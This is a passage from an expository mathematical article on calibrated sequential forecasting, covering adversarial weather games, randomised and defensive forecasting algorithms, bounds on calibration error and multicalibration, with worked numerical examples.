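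Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no method of this kind is calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid published the adversary's simple rule in the same year. Three years earlier, Dawid had proved a seemingly opposite result about Bayesian forecasters, who start with a probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather and forecast each day by conditioning on the past. Such a forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. By her own beliefs, a bet on rain at her forecast price is fair every day. Past information alone determines which days get a 30 percent forecast, so she expects the gains and losses from betting on those days to average out over time, which requires rain on about 30 percent of them.

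The two results are compatible because the Bayesian measures her chance of success by her own beliefs. She gave each outcome the adversary picks a probability of at most 1/2, so she gives the first $T$ outcomes together a probability of at most $2^{-T}$. This bound shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so she is certain that the sequence on which she fails will not occur. Dawid thought this was destructive to the theory that a rational person's beliefs need only be coherent.

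Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a Bayesian who learns every outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated, but that without such feedback this holds only under further conditions. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails and must forecast ten tosses without seeing any of them. They should give heads a 50 percent chance each time, although they know that either all the tosses or none will land heads.

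### The theorem of Foster and Vohra

The adversary's rule works only if the adversary can predict the forecast. If the forecaster chooses at random between several forecasts, the adversary knows the odds but not the result, and can't arrange for all the wet days to fall on the low forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that there is a randomised method whose expected calibration error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the adversary does, so the expected error per round goes to zero.

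Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper on this result, saying the claim "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the 1991 technical report. Hart had found a short proof in 1995 using the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

The minimax theorem concerns games between two players with opposed interests, where each has finitely many strategies and may randomise. Suppose that a player who knows the opponent's strategy, randomised or not, can always find a reply that keeps the expected loss below some level. Then the player also has a single strategy that keeps the expected loss below that level against every opponent. As Hart points out, this looks like the fallacy of concluding that somebody is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. In matching pennies, for example, a player who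 knows which side the opponent will show can always win. A player who doesn't know can win half the time on average by tossing the coin, but no fixed choice of side guarantees that.

### Hart's proof

Hart makes the forecasting game finite by fixing the number of rounds $T$ and allowing only $m$ forecasts, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. When $m = 10$, the forecasts are 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent. The forecaster's loss is the calibration error.

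Suppose instead that the adversary has to reveal its strategy first. The strategy may be random and may depend on everything that has happened, but after any history it implies some probability $q_t$ of rain in the next round. A forecaster who knows the strategy can calculate $q_t$ and announce the nearest allowed forecast $p_t$. The rounding matters because, as *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains, $q_t$ might be different in every round. Without rounding, each forecast would then be in a group of its own, with no errors from other rounds to cancel its error.

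The error in a round splits into two parts,

$$y_t - p_t = (q_t - p_t) + (y_t - q_t).$$

The part $q_t - p_t$ comes from rounding. It is at most $1/(2m)$ in any round and so at most $T/(2m)$ in total. The part $y_t - q_t$ is chance, like the difference between the result of a coin toss and its expected value. Over $n$ rounds with the same forecast, these differences add up to about $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$ at most, on average. The sum over all $m$ forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, $T/m$ times each, which gives $m \cdot \tfrac12\sqrt{T/m} = \tfrac12\sqrt{mT}$. Altogether,

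$$\mathbb{E}[\text{calibration error}] \le \frac{T}{2m} + \frac{\sqrt{mT}}{2}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the rounds over more forecasts, which leaves more noise in each. The two terms are equal at $m = T^{1/3}$, where the bound is $T^{2/3}$. Since a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy can keep the expected error within this bound, the minimax theorem implies that some randomised strategy does so against every adversary, without knowing the adversary's strategy in advance.

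For a million rounds, the best grid has $m = 100$ forecasts. Ignoring constants, the terms $T/m$ and $\sqrt{mT}$ are then 10,000 each, or 0.02 per round together. Hart's more careful bound halves both terms.

| Number of allowed forecasts | Rounding error, at most | Noise, at most | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,600 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,800 | 0.016 |

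In general, guaranteeing an error of $\varepsilon$ per round takes $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. Someone who makes one forecast a day could guarantee an error of 0.1 in under three years, but would need about 2,700 years to guarantee 0.01. Hart notes that this strategy can't do much better, because an adversary can make the noise as large as the bound allows by spreading the true probabilities evenly over the whole range. Forecasters can do slightly better than $T^{2/3}$ by sometimes departing from the rounded true probability, and Dai and Fishelson have reduced the exponent to about 0.663.

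The proof shows that a good strategy exists but doesn't say what it is. In principle, one could look for it by solving the whole game, but there are too many strategies for this to be practical. A deterministic strategy assigns a forecast to every possible history, and ten days of weather have 1,023 histories after which a forecast is due. With ten allowed forecasts, that makes $10^{1023}$ deterministic strategies to randomise over. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) therefore describes the minimax step as an argument for existence and not a practical algorithm.

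### Choosing at random between neighbours

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an algorithm that a person could run with pencil, paper and a source of random numbers. The forecaster divides the scale from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal bands and only ever forecasts the middle of a band. With five bands, the possible forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A forecast is too wet if the fraction of rainy days, among the days it was used, is above the top of its band, and too dry if that fraction is below the bottom. Each day, the forecaster does the following.

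1. If some forecast is neither too wet nor too dry, or has never been used, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower is too wet and the upper too dry, and announce one of them at random.

Such a pair exists whenever every forecast is outside its band. The lowest band starts at 0, so the lowest forecast can't be too dry and must be too wet. Likewise, the highest band ends at 1, so the highest forecast must be too dry. Some forecast that is too wet must therefore have a neighbour above it that is too dry.

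Let $W$ be the lower forecast's surplus, the number of wet days above what the top of its band allows. Let $D$ be the upper forecast's shortage, the number of wet days missing below the bottom of its band. The forecaster announces the lower forecast with probability $D/(D+W)$ and the upper one with probability $W/(D+W)$, so the forecast with the worse record is less likely to be chosen.

Suppose the adversary knows all this and makes it rain whenever the average of the possible forecasts is below 50 percent. In the first five days the forecaster tries each value once. It rains after the forecasts of 10 and 30 percent and stays dry after 50, 70 and 90 percent. The 30 percent forecast now has one wet day, but the top of its band allows only 0.4, so it has a surplus of 0.6. The 50 percent forecast has no wet days, but the bottom of its band requires 0.4, so it has a shortage of 0.4. From day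 6 the forecaster has to randomise, and the next four days might go like this.

| Day | Chance of saying 30% | Chance of saying 50% | Forecast drawn | Weather | Record of that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% | wet | 1 wet day in 2, inside its band |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 50% | dry | 1 in 3, shortage 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 30% | wet | 2 in 2, surplus 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 50% | wet | 2 in 4, inside its band |

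If it rains on day 6, either the surplus at 30 percent grows or the shortage at 50 percent shrinks, depending on which forecast is drawn. If it stays dry, either the surplus shrinks or the shortage grows. The odds of the draw make the expected harm equal the expected benefit whether the adversary chooses rain or a dry day.

To prove this in general, add up the squares of all the surpluses and shortages. When a number $x$ changes by $\delta$, its square changes by $2x\delta + \delta^2$. The two neighbouring bands share an edge $b$. If the forecaster announces the lower forecast and the outcome is $y$, the surplus $W$ changes by $y - b$. If the forecaster announces the upper forecast, the shortage $D$ changes by $b - y$. The expected value of the $2x\delta$ terms is therefore

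$$2(y-b)\left[\frac{D}{D+W}\,W - \frac{W}{D+W}\,D\right] = 0,$$

and this holds for either outcome. Only the $\delta^2$ term remains, and it is at most 1. When the forecaster announces a value whose record is inside its band, the sum of squares also grows by at most 1. After $T$ days the expected sum of squares is at most $T$, and $m$ numbers whose squares add up to $T$ can themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{mT}$. The middle of a band is at most $1/(2m)$ from its edges, so

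$$\mathbb{E}[\text{calibration error}] \le \sqrt{mT} + \frac{T}{2m}.$$

With $m = T^{1/3}$, this bound is again of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and 100 bands it is 15,000, or 0.015 per round, which is a little worse than Hart's bound, but the forecaster needs only two running totals for each band. Foster derived the result from a theorem by David Blackwell that extends the minimax idea to games whose payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

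With 100 bands, the forecaster would choose between values such as 47.5 and 48.5 percent. Foster remarks that the randomisation only hides the last digit of the forecast. The adversary's rule relied only on that digit, since an adversary facing a deterministic forecaster can drive the forecasts towards 50 percent and then exploit tiny differences on either side.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, build a family of methods on the same principle, that today's error should tend to go in the opposite direction to past errors. They call this "backcasting" because the procedure keeps the past record from getting much worse, whatever happens next, rather than trying to predict the weather.

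### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) derives a similar method from a betting game. The game adds a third player, Skeptic, who tries to show that the forecasts are wrong by making money from them. A forecast $p$ is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces a function $S(p)$, the number of tickets he will buy at each possible price, with a negative number meaning that he sells. After outcome $y$, his capital changes by $S(p)(y-p)$. If the forecasts were true probabilities, he could not expect to gain, so a large profit is strong evidence against them.

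Vovk and colleagues proved that if $S$ is a continuous function, the forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from gaining. If $S(p)$ is zero for some $p$, the forecaster announces that $p$ and Skeptic places no bet. If $S$ has no zero, it must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because it is continuous. If it is positive, the forecaster announces 1, and Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that can't pay more than 1. If it is negative, the forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic sells his tickets at a price of 0. The forecaster doesn't need randomisation or any assumption about the weather.

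What the forecasts are worth depends on which bets Skeptic makes. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, begin with the simplest case, where the only requirement is that the forecasts add up to the right number of wet days. Let $E$ be the total error so far, the sum of $y - p$ over past rounds. The forecaster says 1 if $E$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then $E(y-p)$ is never positive, and since

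$$(E + y - p)^2 = E^2 + 2E(y-p) + (y-p)^2,$$

the squared total error grows by at most $(y-p)^2$ in a round. After $T$ rounds the total error is at most $\sqrt{T}$.

In practice this forecaster repeats the previous day's weather. On the ten-day record from the beginning, he would start with 0 and forecast 100 percent on days 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. He predicts five wet days and there were five, so he passes the test perfectly. But it rained on only two of the five days when he forecast 100 percent, and on three of the five days when he forecast 0, so the umbrella vendor would do worse by relying on him than by ignoring him.

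A better test compares each forecast with the record of similar forecasts. A kernel is a function $K(p, p')$ that measures how similar two forecasts are, such as

$$K(p,p') = \exp\left(-\frac{(p-p')^2}{4\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Before round $t$, the forecaster looks at the weighted sum of past errors

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} K(p, p_s)\,(y_s - p_s).$$

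$S_t(p)$ is positive when it has rained more often than predicted on days with forecasts near $p$, and negative when it has rained less often. As before, the forecaster chooses a $p$ at which the sum is zero, or 1 if it is positive everywhere, or 0 if it is negative everywhere.

The proof is the same as in the simple case, with the squared total error replaced by a weighted version,

$$V_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} K(p_s,p_t)\,(y_s-p_s)(y_t-p_t).$$

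Moving from round $t-1$ to round $t$ adds the terms that pair the new error with each earlier one, and the term that pairs it with itself:

$$V_t - V_{t-1} = 2\,(y_t-p_t)\,S_t(p_t) + K(p_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)^2 .$$

The forecaster's choice keeps $(y_t-p_t)S_t(p_t)$ at or below zero for either outcome. $V$ therefore grows by at most $k\,(y_t-p_t)^2$ in round $t$, where $k$ is the similarity of a forecast to itself. Since $(y_t-p_t)^2 \le 1$, it follows that $V_T \le kT$.

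This controls many tests at once. A kernel is a sum of products, $K(p,p') = \sum_j \phi_j(p)\phi_j(p')$, where each $\phi_j$ is a test that gives more weight to some forecasts than to others. Substituting this into the definition of $V_T$ gives

$$V_T = \sum_j \Big(\sum_{t} \phi_j(p_t)(y_t-p_t)\Big)^2 ,$$

so no single test can have a total error above $\sqrt{kT}$. With $k = 1$ and a million rounds, that is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The number of tests may be infinite, because the forecaster only ever computes $K$.

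The kernel can also depend on the context. If two rounds count as similar only when the air pressure was the same on both, the forecaster in effect keeps separate records for falling and steady days and has to be calibrated on each. Perdomo and Recht point out that a forecaster can add together kernels for different purposes. One kernel might enforce calibration and another a low squared error relative to simple rules based on the context, and a forecaster using their sum has both guarantees.

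Vovk and colleagues tested the method with the kernel above and $\sigma = 0.01$ on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. In each round, they searched for the zero of $S_t$ by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. On the random bits, the forecasts were nearly identical to those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, the forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still give about 25 percent after all 1,000 zeros. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but paused for a while around 50 percent.

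### Why continuous tests need no randomness

Defensive forecasting is deterministic, so an adversary that makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent can still attack it. The outcome is easy to work out by hand with the kernel $K(p,p') = 1 - |p-p'|$ and a first forecast of 50 percent.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 58% | 36% | 54% | 40% |
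| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

Before day 2 the only past error is $-0.5$, so the weighted sum is negative everywhere and the forecast is 0. Before day 4 there are two errors of $-0.5$ at 50 percent and one of $+1$ at 0 percent. The forecast is 25 percent, which is equally similar to 0 and 50 percent, so the errors cancel there. Over time, the forecasts approach 50 percent from both sides.

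By the strict definition, the forecaster does as badly as the argument about deterministic methods requires. The calibration error after eight days is 5.1, because almost every forecast forms a group of its own. But the forecasts add up to 3.1 wet days, compared with the 4 that occurred, and the errors just above 50 percent have the opposite sign to those just below. An observer would notice a problem only by treating 49.9 percent and 50 percent as entirely different forecasts. Vovk and colleagues make the same point about observers who can measure forecasts only with finite precision.

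With this kernel, $V_T$ can also be written as

$$V_T = \frac12\Big(\sum_t e_t\Big)^2 + \frac12\int_0^1\Big(\sum_t \mathrm{sign}(p_t-u)\,e_t\Big)^2 du, \qquad e_t = y_t - p_t .$$

The integral averages a test over every threshold $u$. The test adds the errors on forecasts above $u$ and subtracts the errors on forecasts below it. At $u = 1/2$ the test's total error is at least $T/2$ in absolute value. The bound $V_T \le T$ allows this at a single threshold because it only requires the total error to be small at most thresholds.

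The forecaster needs to randomise when a test is discontinuous. A continuous $S_t$ can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, and a forecast at which it is zero is safe for either outcome, even if the adversary knows the forecast. A discontinuous function may be positive below 50 percent and negative from 50 percent up, so that no forecast is safe. The forecaster then has to choose at random between the two sides of the jump, as Foster's algorithm does. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the randomised method is a version of the continuous one in which the forecaster first smooths out the jumps.

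Perdomo and Recht use this connection to turn deterministic forecasts into calibrated ones. The forecaster computes a forecast as above, then rounds it at random to one of the two nearest grid values, more often the closer one. With grid steps of 5 percentage points, 89 percent becomes 90 with probability 0.8 and 85 with probability 0.2. The chance of announcing a given grid value is a continuous, tent-shaped function of the original forecast, equal to 1 at that value and falling to 0 at the grid values on either side.

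A kernel built from these $m+1$ tents has $k \le 1$, because the tents add up to 1 at any forecast. The squared errors of the tents therefore add up to at most $T$, and their absolute errors to at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$. The random rounding adds noise of about the same size, and moving each forecast by up to $1/m$ adds at most $T/m$. Taking $m = T^{1/3}$ again gives a total of order $T^{2/3}$. Perdomo and Recht use a smoother general-purpose kernel, and their bound of order $T^{2/3}$ applies to each grid value separately instead of to the sum.

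Whether a user needs the randomness depends on how sharply their decisions change with the forecast. The umbrella vendor breaks even at a 60 percent chance of rain. If he opens the stall whenever the forecast is at least 60 and the forecasts are deterministic, an adversary can keep exactly those days dry, and he loses 60 euros every time he opens. Suppose he instead opens for a fraction $w(p)$ of the day, which rises steadily from nothing at 58 percent to the whole day at 62. His profit on a day is then

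$$100\,w(p)\,(y-p) + w(p)\,(100p - 60).$$

The first part is a continuous test of the forecasts, so a defensive forecaster can keep that part's average close to zero in the long run. The second part is never below $-0.25$. The vendor therefore loses at most about 25 cents a day on average, even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

A deterministic forecast judged by continuous tests stays calibrated even if the adversary sees it before choosing the outcome, whereas a random forecast loses its guarantee once the adversary sees it. Foster and Hart call forecasts that stay calibrated when seen in advance "leaky". This matters for forecasts of patients' outcomes, because doctors see them and act on them before the outcome is settled.

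## How small can the calibration error be made?

Hart's argument and Foster's algorithm both keep the calibration error to about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Fair coin tosses force an error of about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000. Nobody improved either bound for more than twenty years. Since 2020 researchers have improved both bounds and found that the answer depends heavily on how the error is measured.

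### Why honesty does not minimise the error

Hart's proof uses a forecaster who knows each day's true chance of rain and announces it, rounded to a grid. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, point out that a dishonest forecaster can often do better. Suppose a million days are split into 100 periods of 10,000 days, with a 1 percent chance of rain in the first period, 2 percent in the next, and so on up to 100 percent. The honest forecaster uses 100 different forecasts. For each one, the number of rainy days differs slightly from the predicted number by chance, and these gaps add up to about 3,100 days. A forecaster who says 50.5 percent every day has a single gap of about 330 days.

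The adversary can exploit this by stopping early. After 250,000 days, the constant forecasts add up to 126,250 wet days, but it has rained on only about 32,500. If the adversary keeps every remaining day dry, the error cannot shrink. The adversary can preserve at least half of any error in a similar way, whenever it arises. The error consists of surpluses, at forecasts where it rained more often than predicted, and shortages, at forecasts where it rained less often. If the surpluses make up at least half, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, which never reduces a surplus. Otherwise it keeps every day dry.

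A dishonest forecaster can also cover up old errors. Suppose the forecaster says 50 percent on 100 days when that is the true chance of rain, and it rains on 46 of them, a shortage of 4. Rain then becomes certain, and the forecaster knows this but still says 50 percent for eight more days. Each of these days reduces the shortage by half a day, so it has now rained on 54 of the 108 days with a 50 percent forecast. The forecaster can then switch to 100 percent with no calibration error.

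To prevent this, the adversary has to change the chance of rain in the direction that stops the forecaster from repairing the error. After a shortage at 50 percent, it moves to a lower chance, say 25 percent, where repeating the 50 percent forecast would make the shortage worse on average. If the forecaster then has a surplus at 25 percent, the adversary moves to a chance between 25 and 50 percent. But each move halves the remaining range. After twenty moves the range is narrower than one millionth, so in a game of a million days the forecaster can then repeat a single forecast and add almost no calibration error.

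### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned the question of how many errors the adversary can protect into a board game. The board is a row of empty cells, which stand for chances of rain from low to high. In each round, one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus stands for a surplus and disappears if the pointer later picks a cell to its left. A minus stands for a shortage and disappears if the pointer later picks a cell to its right. The pointer plays the adversary's part and wants as many signs as possible to survive, while the labeler wants as few.

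On a board of seven cells, the pointer can save every sign for three rounds.

| Round | Cell picked | Sign placed | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | plus | `. . . + . . .` |
| 2 | 6 | minus | `. . . + . - .` |
| 3 | 5 | plus | `. . . + + - .` |

If the pointer had picked cell 2 in the second round, the plus in cell 4 would have disappeared. The labeler could have chosen other signs, but the pointer would then have moved in the other direction. Saving $t$ signs this way takes $2^t-1$ cells, so the pointer saves only ten signs on a board of 1,023 cells. Qiao and Valiant save more by nesting the game inside itself. On 255 cells, the pointer can play eight rounds and save all eight signs. On $255^2 = 65{,}025$ cells, it can play 64 rounds and save at least 21. Repeating the construction makes the number of saved signs grow like a power of the number of cells.

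The adversary turns this game into a weather sequence by devoting a long period to each round and making it rain each day with the probability assigned to the chosen cell. If the forecaster stays close to that probability, random variation leaves too many or too few rainy days, and the adversary records this on the board as the labeler's sign. If the forecaster strays from it, the error grows anyway and the adversary stops early. Each sign that survives is an error the forecaster could not cancel. The resulting lower bound was $T^{0.528}$, the first above $\sqrt{T}$. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) raised it to $T^{0.54389}$, with an oblivious adversary who fixes all the weather in advance.

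Dagan and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction. If the rules let the pointer pick a cell again once its sign has gone, a good strategy for the labeler yields a good forecaster. Suppose today's chance of rain is 43 percent and the labeler's strategy calls for a plus. The forecaster says 40 percent on such days, deliberately letting a surplus build up at that forecast. If the chance later falls to 35 percent, the forecaster says 40 percent again and the surplus shrinks. Because the forecaster can often undo rounding errors in this way, it can use a coarser grid, which has fewer distinct forecasts and so produces less random error. The errors that remain correspond to the signs that survive.

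The labeler splits the board in half, then splits each half again, down to single cells. When the pointer moves from the left half to the right half, every minus on the left disappears. The labeler then has room to place more minuses on the right, which leaves fewer pluses there. The reduction at each split may be tiny, but it compounds. A reduction of 1 percent per split, for example, lowers the number of signs left on $n$ cells by a factor of about $n^{0.0145}$. Dagan and colleagues proved that at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs remain after $n$ rounds on $n$ cells, which gives a calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$, but they did not compute a value for $\varepsilon$.

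Dai and Fishelson simplified the strategy enough to search numerically for the best settings. In October 2026 they obtained the first explicit exponent below two thirds, 0.662942288. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to about 9,500. The improvement grows so slowly that the new bound is half the classical one only after nearly $10^{81}$ rounds.

The proofs by Dagan and colleagues and by Dai and Fishelson assume that the forecaster knows the true chance of rain and then invoke the minimax theorem, so they do not supply a practical method. Zhang found a forecaster that runs in polynomial time and matches the error bound of Dagan and colleagues, which is below $T^{2/3}$ by an unspecified margin. It replaces the true chance with an estimate and corrects for the estimate's errors with a method based on Blackwell's theorem, as in Foster's algorithm. The number of steps grows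 like $T^{7/2}$, which for a million rounds is $10^{21}$, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. Foster's rule is therefore the better choice in practice.

The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663. If the pointer could always save a fixed share of $n$ signs in $n$ rounds, the smallest achievable error would be $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, but Dagan and colleagues proved that it cannot always do so.

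### Measuring the error without the jumps

Calibration error is hard to keep small partly because tiny changes to the forecasts can raise it from 0 to about $T/2$. Qiao and Zheng (2024) note in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that sorting the forecasts into bands does not fully solve this problem, because a tiny change can still move a forecast across the edge of a band.

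Smooth calibration error avoids the jumps by limiting how sharply a test can distinguish between similar forecasts. A test $f$ gives each forecast a weight between $-1$ and $1$, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. Then

$$\text{smooth calibration error} = \max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t).$$

In the earlier ten-day record, the number of wet days observed minus the number predicted was 0 at 20 percent, $+1$ at 50 percent and $-0.4$ at 80 percent. Ordinary calibration error in effect gives weight 1 to the 50 percent days and $-1$ to the 80 percent days, for a total of 1.4. A smooth test can't use those weights, because its weights at 50 and 80 percent may differ by at most 0.3. Its largest total comes from weights 1 and 0.7, which give $1 - 0.28 = 0.72$.

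Distance from calibration, which *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) introduced for fixed data, is the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated in hindsight:

$$\text{distance from calibration} = \min_{q} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |p_t - q_t| ,$$

where $q$ ranges over all perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes. For the ten-day record, changing the two 50 percent forecasts to 80 percent is enough, because it rained on four of the five days that would then have an 80 percent forecast. This costs 0.6. No change can cost less, since the original forecasts add up to 4.4 wet days and any calibrated sequence must add up to 5.

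The distance is never larger than the calibration error, because replacing each forecast with the observed frequency on the days it was made yields a calibrated sequence. It is also at least half the smooth calibration error. Qiao and Zheng show that it is at most twice the smooth calibration error plus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### A forecaster who imitates someone peeking at the weather

Qiao and Zheng proved that some forecaster keeps the distance from calibration to order $\sqrt{T}$, but finding it by their method would require solving an enormous game. In *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) gave a simple deterministic method with a proof only a few lines long.

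They imagine a cheat who may look at the weather before choosing between two forecasts. The allowed forecasts are $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. Each day, the cheat picks two neighbouring values such that, relative to the forecasts, the lower has no shortage of rain so far and the upper has no surplus. The cheat then forecasts the upper value if it rains and the lower if it stays dry. The day's error therefore has the opposite sign to the error already recorded at that value, or one of the two is zero. Both are at most 1 in size, so their sum is too. Adding up the errors at all $m+1$ values, the cheat's calibration error never exceeds $m+1$.

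The real forecaster keeps the same records as the cheat, which requires only past weather, and announces either of the two values. This forecast is always within $1/m$ of the cheat's. If $m = 4$ and the forecaster always announces the lower value of the lowest suitable pair, the ten days go as follows.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
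| Lower value (announced) | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Upper value | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Rain | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cheat's choice | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The cheat's calibration error is 0.25, all from the three days when it forecast 75 percent and it rained on two. The announced forecasts differ from the cheat's by 1.25 in total, so their distance from calibration is at most 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. In general, the distance over $T$ days is at most $T/m + m + 1$, and choosing $m = \sqrt{T}$ makes this $2\sqrt{T} + 1$. For a million days, the bound is 2,001, or about 0.002 per day.

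As with defensive forecasting, the guarantee survives even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

### An adversary who makes corrections costly

Under smooth measures of calibration, a forecaster facing $T$ fair coin tosses can keep the error far below $\sqrt{T}$, even though the random variation in the tosses is of that size. Consider a million fair tosses. A forecaster who says 50 percent on the first 500,000 might see about 350 more heads than expected. Saying 50.14 percent on the next 250,000 tosses cancels this surplus on average. Those tosses bring a new random error of about 250, which the forecaster can cancel over the next 125,000, and the errors keep shrinking as this continues. A smooth test barely distinguishes 50 percent from 50.14 percent, so each correction adds only about one unit to the smooth error. Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster facing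 fair tosses can keep the expected distance from calibration to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$. Their adversary, who also used early stopping, forced an error of only order $T^{1/3}$.

Ji and Gu closed the gap in November 2026 with an adversary who makes each correction costly. The adversary tracks $S$, the number of wet days so far minus the number predicted. If $S$ ever reaches $r = \sqrt{T}/3$ in either direction, the adversary freezes the weather so that the error can't shrink. Until then, it makes it rain with probability

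$$q = \frac12 + \frac{S}{4r} .$$

Over a million days, $r$ is 333, so a surplus of 100 wet days raises the chance of rain to 57.5 percent. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster has to say more than 57.5 percent. After a shortage of 100, the chance is 42.5 percent and the forecaster has to say less than that. The corrected forecasts are therefore consistently too extreme, which the test $f(p) = \tfrac12 - p$ detects. Its expected score in a round is

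$$\left(\tfrac12 - p\right)(q-p) = (q-p)^2 - \frac{S}{4r}\,(q-p).$$

In a correction, $q-p$ and $S$ have opposite signs, so the last term increases the score. With fair tosses, only the tiny term $(q-p)^2$ would remain.

Every forecaster must either let $S$ reach the threshold or accumulate a large score on this test, so the expected smooth calibration error is at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$. Over a million days, this is an error of at least 58, which implies a distance of at least 29, still far below the upper bound of 2,001. An oblivious adversary can force the same error by simulating the game in advance against the forecaster's average forecasts.

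### Calibration within groups

A forecaster can be calibrated overall and wrong about every recognisable kind of day. Multicalibration, which, as Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, recount, took its modern form in work by Hébert-Johnson and others in 2018, requires calibration within many groups of rounds at once. A group is a function $g(x,p)$ of the context and the forecast that is 1 for rounds in the group and 0 for the others, or a weight in between. Then

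$$\text{multicalibration error} = \max_{g} \sum_{v} \Big| \sum_{t:\,p_t = v} g(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t - p_t) \Big| ,$$

where $v$ runs over the forecast values. On the ten-day record, take falling-pressure days and steady days as the groups. The constant forecast of 50 percent has an error of 1.5, because it predicts 2.5 wet days in each group and there were 4 and 1. The forecaster in the table has an error of 1.4, and the barometer rule has none. Multicalibration is equivalent to passing a certain class of tests, which is why it matters for outcome indistinguishability.

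Existing algorithms keep this error to about $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log |G|}$ for $|G|$ groups, up to other logarithmic factors. Going from a thousand groups to a million raises the bound by only 41 percent. When there are only a few groups and they depend only on the context, one can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of groups. Three groups require at most eight forecasters, so the exponent of $T$ is the same as for ordinary calibration.

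This does not work when the groups depend on the forecast, because the forecaster learns which groups a round belongs to only after choosing the forecast. In January 2026 *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that three such groups are enough to make $T^{2/3}$ error unavoidable. In its construction the context gives the true chance of rain, which cycles through a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values between 25 and 75 percent, so an honest forecaster only has to copy it. One group contains the rounds where the forecast is too high by at least a small margin, another those where it is too low by at least that margin, and the third those where it is about right.

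Over a million days, with a grid in steps of 1 percentage point, always forecasting 50 percent gives an ordinary calibration error of only about 380, because the forecasts that are too high and too low cancel. But the group of forecasts that are too high contains only the days with a true chance below 50 percent, and the error there is about 64,000. Making deliberately wrong forecasts to cancel the error of honest ones also fails, because the wrong forecasts fall into a different group. An honest forecaster avoids both problems, but the random errors at the 51 forecast values add up to about 2,700. Choosing which days to be honest on can reduce this by at most a constant factor.

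A harder proof in the same paper reaches $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, with groups that depend only on the context. It needs the number of groups to grow roughly like $(\log T)^3$. The groups divide the grid of chances into alternating blocks of various widths, so a forecast far from the stated chance shows up in at least some groups.

The table compares the growth rates for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

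| Measure | Best guarantee | What no forecaster can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 9,500 (10,000 with the classical methods) | 1,800 |
| Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multicalibration error | 10,000 | 10,000 |

### Easier weather

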